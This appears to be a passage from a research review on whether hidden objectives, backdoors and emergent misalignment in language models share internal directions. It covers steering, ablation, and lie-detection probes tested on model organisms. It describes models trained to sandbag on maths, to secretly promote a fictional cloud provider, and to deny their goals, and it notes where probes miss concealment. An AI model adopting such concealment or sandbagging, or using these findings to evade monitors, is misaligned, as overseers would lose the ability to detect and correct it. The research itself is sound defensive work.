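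An SAE can divide one underlying property among several features, though, so a single mechanism might still produce a patchy table. A baseline experiment in the same paper avoids this problem by not using an SAE. Mahmoud and colleagues computed one mean-difference direction from a single backdoor and steered the others with it. This reduced four quite different behaviours (jailbreaks by 80%, refusals by 77%, watching by 62% and the country backdoor by 39%) but had almost no effect on the two sentiment backdoors (0% and 2%).

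It is less clear how special these directions are, because neither the paper nor its appendices compare the five features with random ones for steering, detection or CAFT. This matters because subtracting a large enough vector can disrupt a fragile learned response whatever the vector represents. Unlike ablation, steering can also push an activation far past zero, to values the model never produces by itself. Some of the successes seem too easy to achieve. All five features produced the sentiment backdoor's wrong label on at least 65% of clean prompts, but a direction computed from questions such as "Are you a trustworthy AI?" did so on 100%. Because there are only two labels, a vector that made the model give the same label every time would do equally well.

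The feature selection has a similar gap. Comparing a clean model with a fine-tuned copy picks up everything that fine-tuning changed, including changes unrelated to the trigger. Two of the three source behaviours, password-locking and watching, were trained on data from the same collection of instructions, and the researchers used the same maths problems to look for the features of both. A feature could therefore enter the shared pool through these two alone, because both copies had learned to give short, fixed answers to instructions. A copy trained on the same data to do something harmless would show how many of the five features appear without any backdoor.

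A feature that recognises the triggers of several backdoors may have no part in producing the behaviours. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gaperon, a family of French and English language models that switch language when they meet a certain three-word phrase. The best features detected the phrase nearly perfectly, but many of those from the attention and feed-forward components had little or no effect when ablated or activated. For the German trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model, the best feature in one set of experiments reached an F1 score of 0.946 (1 is perfect), while steering produced German on at most 7% of untriggered prompts. This is a particular concern for the detection results of Mahmoud and colleagues, who made each clean prompt by deleting the trigger from a triggered one, so a feature that responds to odd text would separate the two.

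CAFT might have prevented the backdoor by preventing learning in general. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the trained models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64.0% after CAFT and 63.3% after ordinary training, which suggests CAFT did no general damage to that model. But Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B scored about 25% with either method, no better than guessing, so their results can't show that CAFT preserved any ability. Qwen3-8B, the model with the most detailed results, is missing from the MMLU comparison. For the Gemma models, the researchers also lowered the learning rate tenfold to keep CAFT stable. If the ordinary runs kept the higher rate, slower learning alone could explain part of the difference between the two methods.

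The shared features were mostly ineffective for detecting or controlling two kinds of backdoor. Steering weakened the BadEdit backdoor by at most 42%, and detectors scored about 0.52 on it. The other was an *inductive backdoor*, in which a model learns an association from its training data and extends it to new subjects. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on data that paired the year 2027 with Israeli food and other years with food from a mixture of countries. When a prompt was dated 2027, the model favoured Israel even on unrelated questions, for example by naming Mossad as the best intelligence agency. The five shared features were barely active, and the only two features that reliably controlled the bias were specific to Hebrew text and Israel-related content.

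This exception, the inductive backdoor, deserves more weight than one failure among eight because it is the closest of these behaviours to a hidden objective. It involves a secret geopolitical loyalty, as some AuditBench models do, and the model extended what it had learned to cases outside its training, as the Anthropic model from the first section did. The backdoor's features were specific to its content.

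### Eight backdoors in one model

Mahmoud and colleagues compared separate copies of a model, so no two backdoors shared a network. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) put eight backdoors into one model, which allows a direct test of whether removing one affects the rest. The backdoors came in four pairs: continue in French or German, describe something good or bad, write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and use only capital or only small letters. Each backdoor had a trigger of three unusual words. To remove one, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text in which its trigger appeared and nothing unusual followed.

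Removing one backdoor often removed others. In Llama 3.1 8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger, or either of the letter-case triggers, also disabled the French one. The same amount of training on text without triggers left all the backdoors working, so additional training alone does not explain the loss. In the Gaperon models, whose language-switching backdoors were trained in during their original training, removing the backdoor for one language also removed the other.

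The model may have learned to ignore any three strange words in a row, which Bouger and colleagues acknowledge could explain some of the effect. It can't explain all of it, because the triggers for the two fixed sentences have the same form, yet those backdoors kept success rates near 100% when the researchers removed backdoors from the other pairs. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did weaken some of the others, so the influence ran one way. A common mechanism for all eight would not produce this pattern, but it fits the unequal entanglement described in the previous section, where one behaviour uses everything another does and more.

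Bouger and colleagues also compared the removals' effects inside the model. For the French backdoor, for example, they used prompts containing its trigger and recorded how much each removal changed the output of every attention head and feed-forward block. They then compared this profile of changes with the one from removing the French backdoor itself. The closer the two profiles were, the less of the French backdoor survived. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between profile distance and survival averaged 0.93. The measure records the size of each component's change but not its direction, so it can't show that the backdoors share a direction.

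### Emergent misalignment and the convergent direction

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then gave alarming answers, such as praise for dictators, to questions unrelated to programming. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. Others later produced this effect, called emergent misalignment, by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

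If fine-tuning on medical data and fine-tuning on financial data both cause general misbehaviour, they may change the same thing in the model. Soligo, Turner and colleagues tested this in 2025, and Nadaf gives the details of their results. They computed a mean-difference direction for each of several misaligned fine-tunes of one base model. The cosine between any two of these directions was above 0.8 at all but four layers. Ablating a direction from one fine-tune removed 78% and 90% of the misalignment in others. By the previous section's criteria, the geometry and cross-ablation results together indicate something close to a shared direction.

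The ablation's effect depended on where the researchers applied it. One fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 17% of the time. Ablating the direction at every layer cut the rate to 0.25%, and ablating it at layer 24 alone cut it to 4%. But removing the direction from just the adapter's update (the vector that the fine-tuned weights add to the residual stream) lowered the rate only to 13%.

The gap between 0.25% and 13% makes sense if the adapter barely writes along the shared direction. Its update had a cosine of 0.04 with the direction, so projecting the direction out removed only 0.16% of the update's squared length. Ablating the direction at every layer also removes whatever later layers add along it in response to the adapter, and those layers' weights come largely from the base model. Plausibly, the adapter writes along some other direction, and computation already present in the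 base model converts this into the activity that all the misaligned models share.

Nadaf advises against reading the cosine of 0.04 as proof of two separate channels. It is nearly three times the typical cosine between random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions, and the effects of the update and of the shared direction become more alike in later layers, reaching a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40. Arturi and colleagues (2025) also report that fine-tunes on different narrow tasks change similar low-rank subspaces of the parameters. This is compatible with the cosine of 0.04, because updates from different fine-tunes can resemble one another without pointing along the direction they produce in later layers.

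### A persona subspace present before training

Soligo and colleagues found their direction by comparing misaligned models with the model they were trained from, so they could not show that it mattered before that training. Nadaf looked for it in an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model generated an answer once, then processed it after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other describing the same speaker as cautious. Since the words of the answer were identical, the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. For each of four subject areas, including code, the four main directions of this difference formed a *persona subspace*.

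The average overlap between two subjects was 0.51 on the scale from the previous section, against 0.0008 for random subspaces. This difference is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the same procedure applied to writing style gave an overlap of 0.80. A contrast such as formal versus casual looks much the same whatever the subject, and so may a contrast between reckless and cautious. However, the persona subspaces were not just capturing style, because the core they share had an overlap of only 0.18 with the corresponding core for style.

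The causal tests provide stronger evidence than the geometry. Ablating the subspace throughout fine-tuning prevented the misalignment entirely, while ablating a random subspace of the same rank made almost no difference. Nadaf also added the subspace's direction to the model that had never been fine-tuned. As the dose rose, misaligned answers went from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, and at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misalignment at any dose. The backdoor work lacked these random controls. However, the random subspace matched the real one only in rank, not in how much of the model's activity it carried.

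The ablation also removed the behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Nadaf had planned to count the intervention as selective only if the model's score for giving bad advice in the trained subject fell by no more than five points. It fell from 90% to zero. Perhaps being a reckless adviser in one field is already part of the general persona, or perhaps the ablated model had lost the ability to take on any character. The difference would matter for hidden objectives, because we cannot use a model that is unable to learn a goal to find out which features the goal would have used. In a related experiment that Nadaf describes, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) ablated a persona direction during training on insecure code. The model still learned to write the code, but its rate of broad misalignment was 1.6%, compared with 4.75% without ablation and 4.4% when a random direction was ablated.

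Nadaf repeated the training-time experiment in the weights, preventing the relevant matrices from changing along the persona subspace. Misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% in an unrestricted run. This agrees with what Soligo and colleagues found when they edited the adapter's update. The models' activations have something in common that the weight changes do not seem to put there directly.

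### Attention heads in three fine-tunes

Different components could produce similar directions. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the components responsible in three LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one trained on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on extreme sports. They focused on *attention heads*, which carry information from one token to another. This model has 16 heads in each of its 36 layers.

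For each fine-tune, they computed a misalignment direction from 50 pairs of good and bad answers. They then took one attention head's output from the fine-tuned model, substituted it for the same head's output in the base model, and measured how far the activations at layer 23 moved towards that direction. They ranked all 368 heads below that layer by the size of this shift. Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were in the top five for every fine-tune. Random sets of five would have 0.001 heads in common on average, or 0.014 if only the 96 heads in layers 17 to 22 had a real chance of selection.

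Next they reversed the replacement, giving each misaligned model the base model's output for its own top five heads.

| Fine-tune | Misaligned answers before | After replacing its top five heads | After replacing five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The figures for random heads are averages over ten sets from the same layers. In every fine-tune, replacing the selected heads reduced misalignment more than replacing any of the ten random sets, and coherence did not suffer. The effect is large in the financial and sports models, but more than half of the medical model's misalignment remained. The experiment replaced each model's own five heads, two of which were not shared by all three models, so the table doesn't show the effect of the shared heads alone.

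Haseeb and Tahir tested those three heads by transplanting their outputs between misaligned models. Replacing the heads' outputs with the base model's reduced a misaligned model's preference for the bad answers. Using outputs from a different misaligned model instead restored an average of between 59% and 119% of the lost preference, depending on the pair, so the heads are close to interchangeable for this purpose. However, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to prepared answers, and did not test whether transplanted heads make a model write misaligned answers of its own.

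Some features of the design make agreement between the three models more likely. All three directions came from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical model had written. Models with a common base represent the same text in much the same way, so the directions would have been similar even if fine-tuning had done little. Haseeb and Tahir then ranked the heads by how far they moved each model towards nearly the same target. All three runs used one random seed, and the final tests used only nine prompts. Haseeb and Tahir also trained a fourth model on good medical advice, and replacing the medical model's five heads in that model had almost no effect on its preferences. But they did not rank the fourth model's own heads, which would have shown whether the three shared heads are just the ones this kind of fine-tuning changes most.

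### What a common starting point explains

Each of these comparisons starts from a single base model, so the fine-tunes may share a direction only because the base model already had it. If the base model has a feature for speaking as a reckless adviser, making that feature more active will fit both bad medical advice and bad financial advice, and takes a smaller change than building a new one. The two fine-tunes would then end up with the same direction.

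There is direct evidence that the model's state before fine-tuning matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the activations that questions produced before fine-tuning to predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer them. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models gave worse answers to questions that lay nearer to the training data in the base model's activation space. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data.

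Backdoor training can reuse parts a model already has. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) traced the language switches in the Gaperon models to particular attention heads and found that these heads overlap substantially with the ones that normally represent the output language. Some of them serve both the French and the German trigger. Two backdoors that use the model's ordinary mechanism for choosing a language will naturally look related. Such sharing isn't guaranteed, since Antoun and colleagues found that the features for the French and German triggers partly coincide in the 8-billion-parameter model but remain separate in the 1-billion-parameter one.

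The origin of a shared feature may not matter for detecting hidden objectives, provided that every fine-tune of the base model uses it. It matters more for the claim that the objectives themselves are shared, because a model with two hidden goals could use one existing persona for both and store the content of each elsewhere. Ablating the persona might then suppress both goals without removing the information that distinguishes them. Hidden objectives also may not all need such a persona. Reckless medical advice and reckless financial advice recognisably come from the same sort of character, but opposing AI regulation and putting chocolate in omelettes are harder to attribute to a single character.

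Li and colleagues show that harmful fine-tunes don't always lead to the same direction, although they should if the base model has one ready-made misalignment feature. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions for bad medical and risky financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, which agrees with the earlier work, but the cosine between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Ablating the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while ablating the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. The increase might come from general disruption, since the comparison has no random direction, but if the two models shared a misalignment direction, the rate should have fallen.

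The form of the training data seems to explain much of the disagreement. Li and colleagues rewrote the bad medical advice as programming exercises without changing its content. In a Qwen model, the directions from the two versions had a cosine of 0.46, while the directions from bad medical advice and from a data set of unpopular tastes in art and music, both written as ordinary conversation, had a cosine of 0.80 despite their different content. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misaligned behaviour also spread readily from one subject to another when the type of task stayed the same, but much less when it changed.

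This limits what the convergence results can show. The three fine-tunes that Nadaf compared and the three that Haseeb and Tahir compared use the same sets of medical, financial and sports advice, all in the form of a user asking for help and an assistant giving a bad answer, so the two studies' results are less independent than they appear. Nadaf found that code has the same persona subspace as the other subjects, but that finding concerns what the base model can represent when told that a speaker is reckless. It is compatible with the result for insecure code, because training on insecure code may leave that subspace largely unchanged. Hidden objectives taught through similar conversations could also appear to share a mechanism because their training data is similar. AuditBench installs each of its 14 behaviours by two different methods, so researchers could test this by comparing two objectives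 taught by the same method with one objective taught by both.

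## The case for a concealment signal shared across hidden goals

Models do not disclose their hidden objectives, however researchers teach them. Because all hidden objectives have this in common, even independent ones could share a concealment signal.

The main evidence comes from two studies of nearly the same models, with apparently opposite results. In June, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that lie-detecting probes did poorly on models with trained hidden goals. In October, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reported that more capable probes succeed on most of these models. These are the closest tests so far of a concealment signal in models with hidden objectives, but both look for lies, and a model can conceal something without lying.

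### Does the model believe its own denial?

Both studies count a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. A model that denies a trained goal may not be lying by this definition. It may have learned the denial as a reflex, or it may believe it has no such goal. A lie detector that does not flag the denial would then be correct, but the experimenters would count this as a failure.

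Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that the models hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. AuditBench is one of these families, and its validation covered only the models' behaviour. Part of the problem may be the base model for both AuditBench and the public copy of Anthropic's organism, Llama 3.3 70B, whose self-reports are unreliable. The unmodified Llama reported having a hidden objective. The copy of Anthropic's organism answered yes when asked if it had a hidden objective and no when asked if it had a secret one, then reported a secret objective to take over the world. When asked about four AuditBench behaviours it had not been trained to have, the unmodified Llama reported having them 17.5% to 20% of the time, while two Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time.

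Cooney and colleagues therefore built new organisms on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, two reasoning models, which write out a *chain of thought* before they answer. For each of seven behaviours, the researchers wrote a system prompt (instructions that precede the conversation) telling the model to reason openly about the behaviour but deny it in its answers. They collected responses under this prompt, had another model make small corrections, and fine-tuned Qwen on the responses with the prompt removed. Four of the behaviours, such as inventing citations in answers about AI safety, come from AuditBench. In the other three, the model assumes that the user is a woman, assumes that the user is a man, or deliberately gets maths questions wrong when they are in English. For one behaviour, one of the two base models did not lie consistently after training, which left 13 organisms.

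The researchers' main evidence of belief is the models' chain of thought. Asked whether the user is male or female, a gender organism writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female and should deny knowing, and then denies it. The researchers discarded every transcript whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. But they had trained the models on such reasoning, so it could also be a habit. They gave the gender and maths organisms tasks in which the belief matters but nobody asks about it. One task was to translate a sentence into French, where the form of the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms acted on their trained belief in 78% of these tasks on Qwen 3.6 and 60% on Qwen 3.5. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming. The four AuditBench behaviours had no such test, so for them the chain of thought is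 the only evidence.

Cooney and colleagues point out that this check is circular. Showing that a model secretly believes something already means detecting a lie, so researchers can only verify model organisms whose lies show up somewhere. A model that kept its goal out of its reasoning would fail the check, even though a lie detector would be most useful for that kind of model.

Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three grounds for saying that a model believes something: the conversation clearly states the fact, the model asserts it once the pressure to lie is gone, or the model did well on training data that required the belief. For trained goals, the evidence is of the third kind, which is open to the objection about reflexes. The study therefore also adopts the chain-of-thought check and keeps only denials whose reasoning reveals the goal.

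### The same organisms, four months apart

The best probe in the June study reads the token at which the model answers yes or no to the question "did you lie in the last message?" Cooney and colleagues trained it on answers about which country a famous city is in, with the model instructed to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They trained a new probe for each organism and scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, where guessing gives 0.5. The median was 0.81 when the Qwen models lied under instruction and 0.65 on the trained organisms. A probe based on an earlier design from Apollo Research, a safety organisation, fell from 0.85 to 0.52.

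Fine-tuning seems to be what hurt the Did-You-Lie probe. The probe still scored 0.85 on an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B that was given the gender system prompt instead of being trained on the behaviour. The Apollo probe scored 0.5 even on this model, so it apparently cannot detect this kind of lie.

These figures understate how well the probes worked, because balanced accuracy depends on a threshold. The researchers had chosen a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, and it was poorly suited to the organisms' denials. Median AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, was 0.75 for both probes. The later study therefore improved on a weak signal that these probes had already detected.

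Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation, compiled FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. In nearly all of them, a reader can tell from the conversation or from common knowledge whether the assistant's last statement is false. Typically the assistant gives a true or false answer, the user asks whether it was accurate, and the assistant says yes or no. The dataset includes all four combinations of a true or false answer with a yes or no reply, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting that the first answer was false.

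Their most elaborate probe, the *axial probe*, is a neural network with 7.6 million parameters that reads six layers at every token of the last exchange. To test an organism, the researchers asked it about its own goal, which it falsely denied, and about other organisms' goals, which it truthfully denied. They deleted the chain of thought, so anything the probe detected came from the weights and the visible conversation. They then added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtracted the probe's score for the answer "No" from its score for "Yes".

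All eight organisms use Qwen3.6-27B. Seven come from the June study, and Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth, bird-labs. In the table, "self-report" is the log-probability the model gives to "No" minus the log-probability it gives to "Yes" when asked whether it responded truthfully, so it requires no probe.

| Organism's hidden behaviour | Axial probe (AUROC) | Self-report (AUROC) | Lies the probe catches at a 2% false-positive rate |
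|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a fictional cloud provider (bird-labs) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Praises Anthropic researchers' work uncritically | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Presents itself as better than rival AIs | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
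| Gets English maths questions wrong (math-sandbagger) | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |
| Median | 0.91 | 0.91 | 40% |

Topic differences can't explain the probe's results as a whole, even though each organism lies about one topic and its honest denials concern others. If questions about gender raised the score in every model, the probe would do better on the gender organisms and worse on the rest, which answer those questions honestly. If the probe detected only topic, its performance would average out near 0.5 across the organisms.

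The self-report column is a stronger challenge to the probe. Its median is 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe, and it does far better on the gender organisms. Concealment training taught these models to deny their goals, but left them measurably less likely to confirm the denial when asked a follow-up question. So the models do seem to encode that their denials are false, but the probe has found little that their output probabilities don't already reveal.

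### What made the difference

The 163,016 transcripts account for only part of the improvement in Hollinsworth and colleagues' comparison. On the seven organisms from the June study, with honest answers to control questions as the contrast, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, against 0.75 for Did-You-Lie. Single-layer linear probes trained on the new data scored between 0.74 and 0.86 at the four deeper layers. With a simple probe, the new data and other differences between the comparisons therefore added at most about 0.11, and nothing at the worst layer. The rest of the improvement came from reading more layers and tokens. The other differences include the test questions and the June figure's averaging over two base models, so the effect of the data alone could be smaller still.

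In this comparison, the axial probe's input also included the chain of thought. If the reasoning mentions that the user is female and the answer denies knowing this, the transcript contradicts itself, and FIBS trains probes to detect such contradictions. The gender organisms averaged 0.95 here, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 when the researchers deleted the reasoning, although the honest answers also differed.

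When the reasoning is deleted, the axial probe's elaborate architecture hardly matters. An ensemble of six linear probes, one for each layer, had a median of 0.90 over the eight organisms. On the organism that assumes the user is a woman, it scored 0.90 and the axial probe scored 0.81. For anyone interested in directions, that median is probably the most useful number in the study, because it means that one direction per layer is enough to read most of the signal.

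### When the goal is not active

Hollinsworth and colleagues designed bird-labs to be a model whose denial is false with some customers and honest with others. A line in the system prompt gives the customer's tier. When enterprise customers ask about graphics processors, the model steers them towards renting from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and denies doing so. With free customers, it behaves like the original Qwen. It recommended Bird Labs in response to 158 of 159 test questions from enterprise customers and none of 159 from free customers, and it denied the goal to both groups.

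The axial probe separated the enterprise denials from honest answers almost perfectly. At the threshold that flagged 94% of the enterprise denials, it flagged only 2% of the free-tier ones. Both tiers use the same weights and nearly the same conversations, so the probe is not simply detecting that a goal was trained into the model or how the model phrases a denial. However, the free-tier AUROC was 0.75, well above chance. Some of the goal may leak into the free tier, or questions about cloud providers may score slightly higher whether or not the answer is true.

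The researchers suggest that the tiers bring out two personas, and that the free-tier persona "believes" it has no hidden goal. A simpler explanation is that the adapter learned a switch, much like the backdoors in the previous section, and that the model does not compute the goal while the switch is off. The scores are consistent with both explanations. In either case, a goal can be present in the weights but leave little trace when the model denies having it, so even a good probe could miss the goal if the auditor never brings out the right persona. Two goals that belong to different personas might also look independent only because no single conversation activates both.

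Bird-labs nearly fits the 2×2 design described earlier, because a password makes it admit its goal in 99 of 100 enterprise conversations. Probe scores for those admissions would show whether the signal disappears when the model stops lying, but the reported comparisons use only denials.

Hollinsworth and colleagues give a similar explanation for their worst result, an AUROC of 0.63 on math-sandbagger. In its reasoning, this organism tends to write that it is *trained* to underperform, while others write that they know or do something, so it may not believe in that moment that it has a hidden goal. To test this, they inserted an earlier turn in which the organism carried out its hidden behaviour. The AUROC rose to 0.93, and it also rose for the other seven organisms.

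Making the goal active may well have produced the rise, but two other things could have too. The lies now followed a turn in which the model misbehaved and the honest denials followed a turn in which it did not, so a probe that reacts to earlier misbehaviour would also improve. And when a model denies underperforming just after a deliberate mistake, it contradicts something in the conversation, which makes the case more like the probe's training data. If researchers explain every miss by saying that the model did not really believe it was lying, no result could show that the probe had failed. The tests by Cooney and colleagues are some evidence against that explanation here, since their maths organisms nearly always reasoned about underperforming, although they did so while solving problems and not while answering questions about themselves.

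### Eight probes or one signal

For each organism, Hollinsworth and colleagues ran their dataset through the model with its adapter attached and trained a new probe on the activations. Within most of these organisms, the direction that marks ordinary falsehoods also marks false denials of a goal. That direction could still differ between organisms, because each retrained probe would find whichever direction its own organism uses.

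To show that the direction is shared, researchers would have to apply one organism's probe unchanged to the others, or at least measure the angles between the probes. The reported results for hidden goals include neither test. Small adapters on a common base model probably leave its representation of falsehood largely unchanged, so transfer is a reasonable guess. But probes for instructed lying often fail on other kinds of deception, as the next section describes.

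One method in the study did use a fixed reader, called an *activation oracle*. This is a language model with an adapter that lets it answer questions about another model's activations without seeing the text behind them. The non-profit research lab Transluce trained the oracle on the base model's activations, and Hollinsworth and colleagues applied it to all eight organisms, asking whether the assistant had responded truthfully. Its AUROC ranged from 0.80 on math-sandbagger to 1.00 on bird-labs, with a median of 0.94. So false denials look similar enough across these organisms for one reader to recognise them without retraining. But the oracle is a 27-billion-parameter model that receives all 64 layers at every token. It could have learned to recognise many different patterns, so its success is no evidence for a single direction.

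None of this is causal evidence either. The ablation test described earlier, in which the models should admit their goals but keep pursuing them, would be far more informative than another detection score.

### Falsehood without concealment, and concealment without falsehood

Hollinsworth and colleagues exclude statements that are misleading but true. This makes their labels much more reliable, but it also means that their probes target something narrower than concealment, because a model can hide a goal by not mentioning it. Anthropic's model organism puts chocolate in an omelette without asserting anything false, and bird-labs can recommend its favourite provider in sentences that are all true. These models lie only when someone asks about the goal. A falsehood probe might therefore activate when a model denies its goal but not while the model pursues it.

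A model can also lie without having a goal to hide, as when a prompt tells it to give a wrong answer about geography. Both studies train probes on lies like this. The probes work to some extent on hidden goals, which suggests that they detect something about false statements in general.

Researchers could distinguish a concealment signal from a falsehood signal with an organism that protects its goal by declining to discuss it. Such an organism conceals its goal without lying, so only a concealment signal should be active. All eight organisms here deny their goals outright, so researchers cannot use them to tell the two signals apart.

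### Watching concealment arrive in training

The public copy of Anthropic's organism offers another approach, because Sheshadri and colleagues released it at each stage of training. Like the original, it was trained first on documents about the biases, then to exploit them, and finally to conceal its objective. The concealment stage used pairs of answers, one revealing the objective and the other hiding it. Before this stage, an automated interrogator could get the model to reveal its objective. Afterwards the confession rate was close to zero, even when the interrogator knew the secret. The model still exploited the biases as much as before, so adding concealment left the goal largely intact, as in AuditBench.

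Concealment does not always stay within the assistant role. Anthropic's original model concealed less when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, which hinted that concealment was tied to the assistant role, but the copy revealed almost nothing there after the final stage.

The feature that Sheshadri and colleagues found across many of the biases provides little evidence about concealment. It is active when the model exploits a bias, and in the original Llama it responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry.

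In *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, the independent researcher Hoffend looked for features of concealment itself, following up Hoffend's earlier comparison of 3,573 pairs of answers from the final training stage. Hoffend ran each answer through the model without the conversation that led to it, averaged the activations at layer 50, and converted them into SAE features. Of about 65,000 features, 43 were more active on the concealing answers after a correction for the number of tests. Pairs that differed in exploiting biases rather than in concealment showed no such difference. The effect vanished when Hoffend included the rest of the conversation.

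Concealing and confessing answers are worded differently, so any feature that responds to their wording will separate them. One of the prominent features responds to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another to answers that begin by praising the question. To see what training contributed, Hoffend passed the same texts through the untrained Llama and through the model at each stage. The table gives the average activation on concealing answers minus the average on confessing ones.

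| Feature | Untrained Llama | After the documents | After exploitation training | After concealment training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53054 (praise) | 0.020 | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.040 |
| 6725 (stock phrases) | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| 33404 | 0.000 | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| 57634 | 0.028 | −0.017 | −0.037 | 0.017 |

Hoffend concludes that the features for praise and stock phrases emerge only with concealment training, which is roughly right for the stock phrases. But the praise feature already shows half of its final difference in the untrained Llama, so the last training stage partly restored what earlier stages had removed. Feature 33404 appears to be a product of training because it is absent from the untrained model, but it is strongest before concealment training.

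This evidence deserves modest weight. Both analyses are forum posts by one author, who acknowledges using a statistical test for unpaired data on paired answers. Hoffend did not steer or ablate any of the features, so the features may not contribute to the concealment. The model also has only one objective, so the analyses cannot test whether it would hide a second one in the same way.

### Secrets that stay readable

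If only the hiding is shared, the content of each goal should remain distinct inside the model, perhaps even while the model denies having that goal. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea by training three families of models to hide secret facts instead of goals. The Taboo models give hints about a word, such as "gold", but never say it. The second family follows an encoded instruction in its prompt but refuses to reveal the instruction. The third tailors its advice to a user of one gender but denies knowing the user's gender.

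Cywiński and colleagues checked that the models had learned their secrets by giving them tasks that depend on the secret. The models did about as well as a base model given the secret in its prompt. Cooney and colleagues found the belief less stable in later tests, where the model meant to assume the user was female assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

One of their reading methods was the *logit lens*, which converts an activation from a middle layer into the words the model would predict if it stopped computing there. In an example the researchers chose for its clarity, a model says it has no information about the user's gender while the logit lens produces words for women. To measure this more fairly, they had a smaller model guess the secret from a single conversation. On ordinary requests, words from the logit lens or descriptions of SAE features made the guesses more accurate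 in most settings. The same information from the models before fine-tuning generally didn't help, so the fine-tuning had put the secret there.

When someone asked directly about the secret, these methods helped less with gender and the encoded instruction, and hardly at all with Taboo. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without retrieving its secret, so the secret is active in only a fraction of the responses. If so, the model can conceal something without representing it, as one would expect from a general concealment mechanism. Lie-detection probes may also miss such denials, because a model that does not retrieve its secret may not represent its denial as false.

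Getting the models to state their secrets was often easier than reading the secrets from their activations. When the researchers began the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:", the guesser succeeded over 90% of the time for gender and the encoded instruction. The concealment in those models was shallow and left the hidden content intact. The Taboo models resisted better because fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the English word itself, though asking for the word in another language helped to get around this. Their concealment was at least partly tied to what they were hiding, and a signal of that kind would not carry over to a model with a different secret.

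## The case for independent directions

A probe trained on one kind of deception often fails on another. Some researchers conclude that models have no general representation of deceiving, only separate ones for behaviors such as lying, evading and bluffing. If they are right, hidden objectives are unlikely to all share a concealment signal, because objectives hidden in different ways would involve different representations.

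### Sixteen kinds of deception

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, describes a widely used kind of deception probe. The model processes the same factual statement after two prompts, one telling it to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one, and a linear probe is trained to distinguish the two conditions. The training data leaves out the last few tokens of each statement. It might include "The blue whale is the", but not the word that makes the sentence true or false, so the probe has to rely on the effect of the instruction.

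Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, replaced the general instruction with more specific ones. They took 16 types of deception, including forgery, evasion, concealment and white lies, from a 1991 taxonomy and trained a probe for each type on a pair of prompts. They tested the probes on ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers from the same model, Gemma 2 9B.

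The general probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement scored 0.721. When the researchers picked the best type-specific probe for each dataset, the mean rose to 0.797. Most of the improvement came in situations where the model has a reason to lie. On questions from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict what they believe, a probe for dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. On a dataset of plain lies told on request, the general probe scored 0.984 and the best type-specific one scored 0.985.

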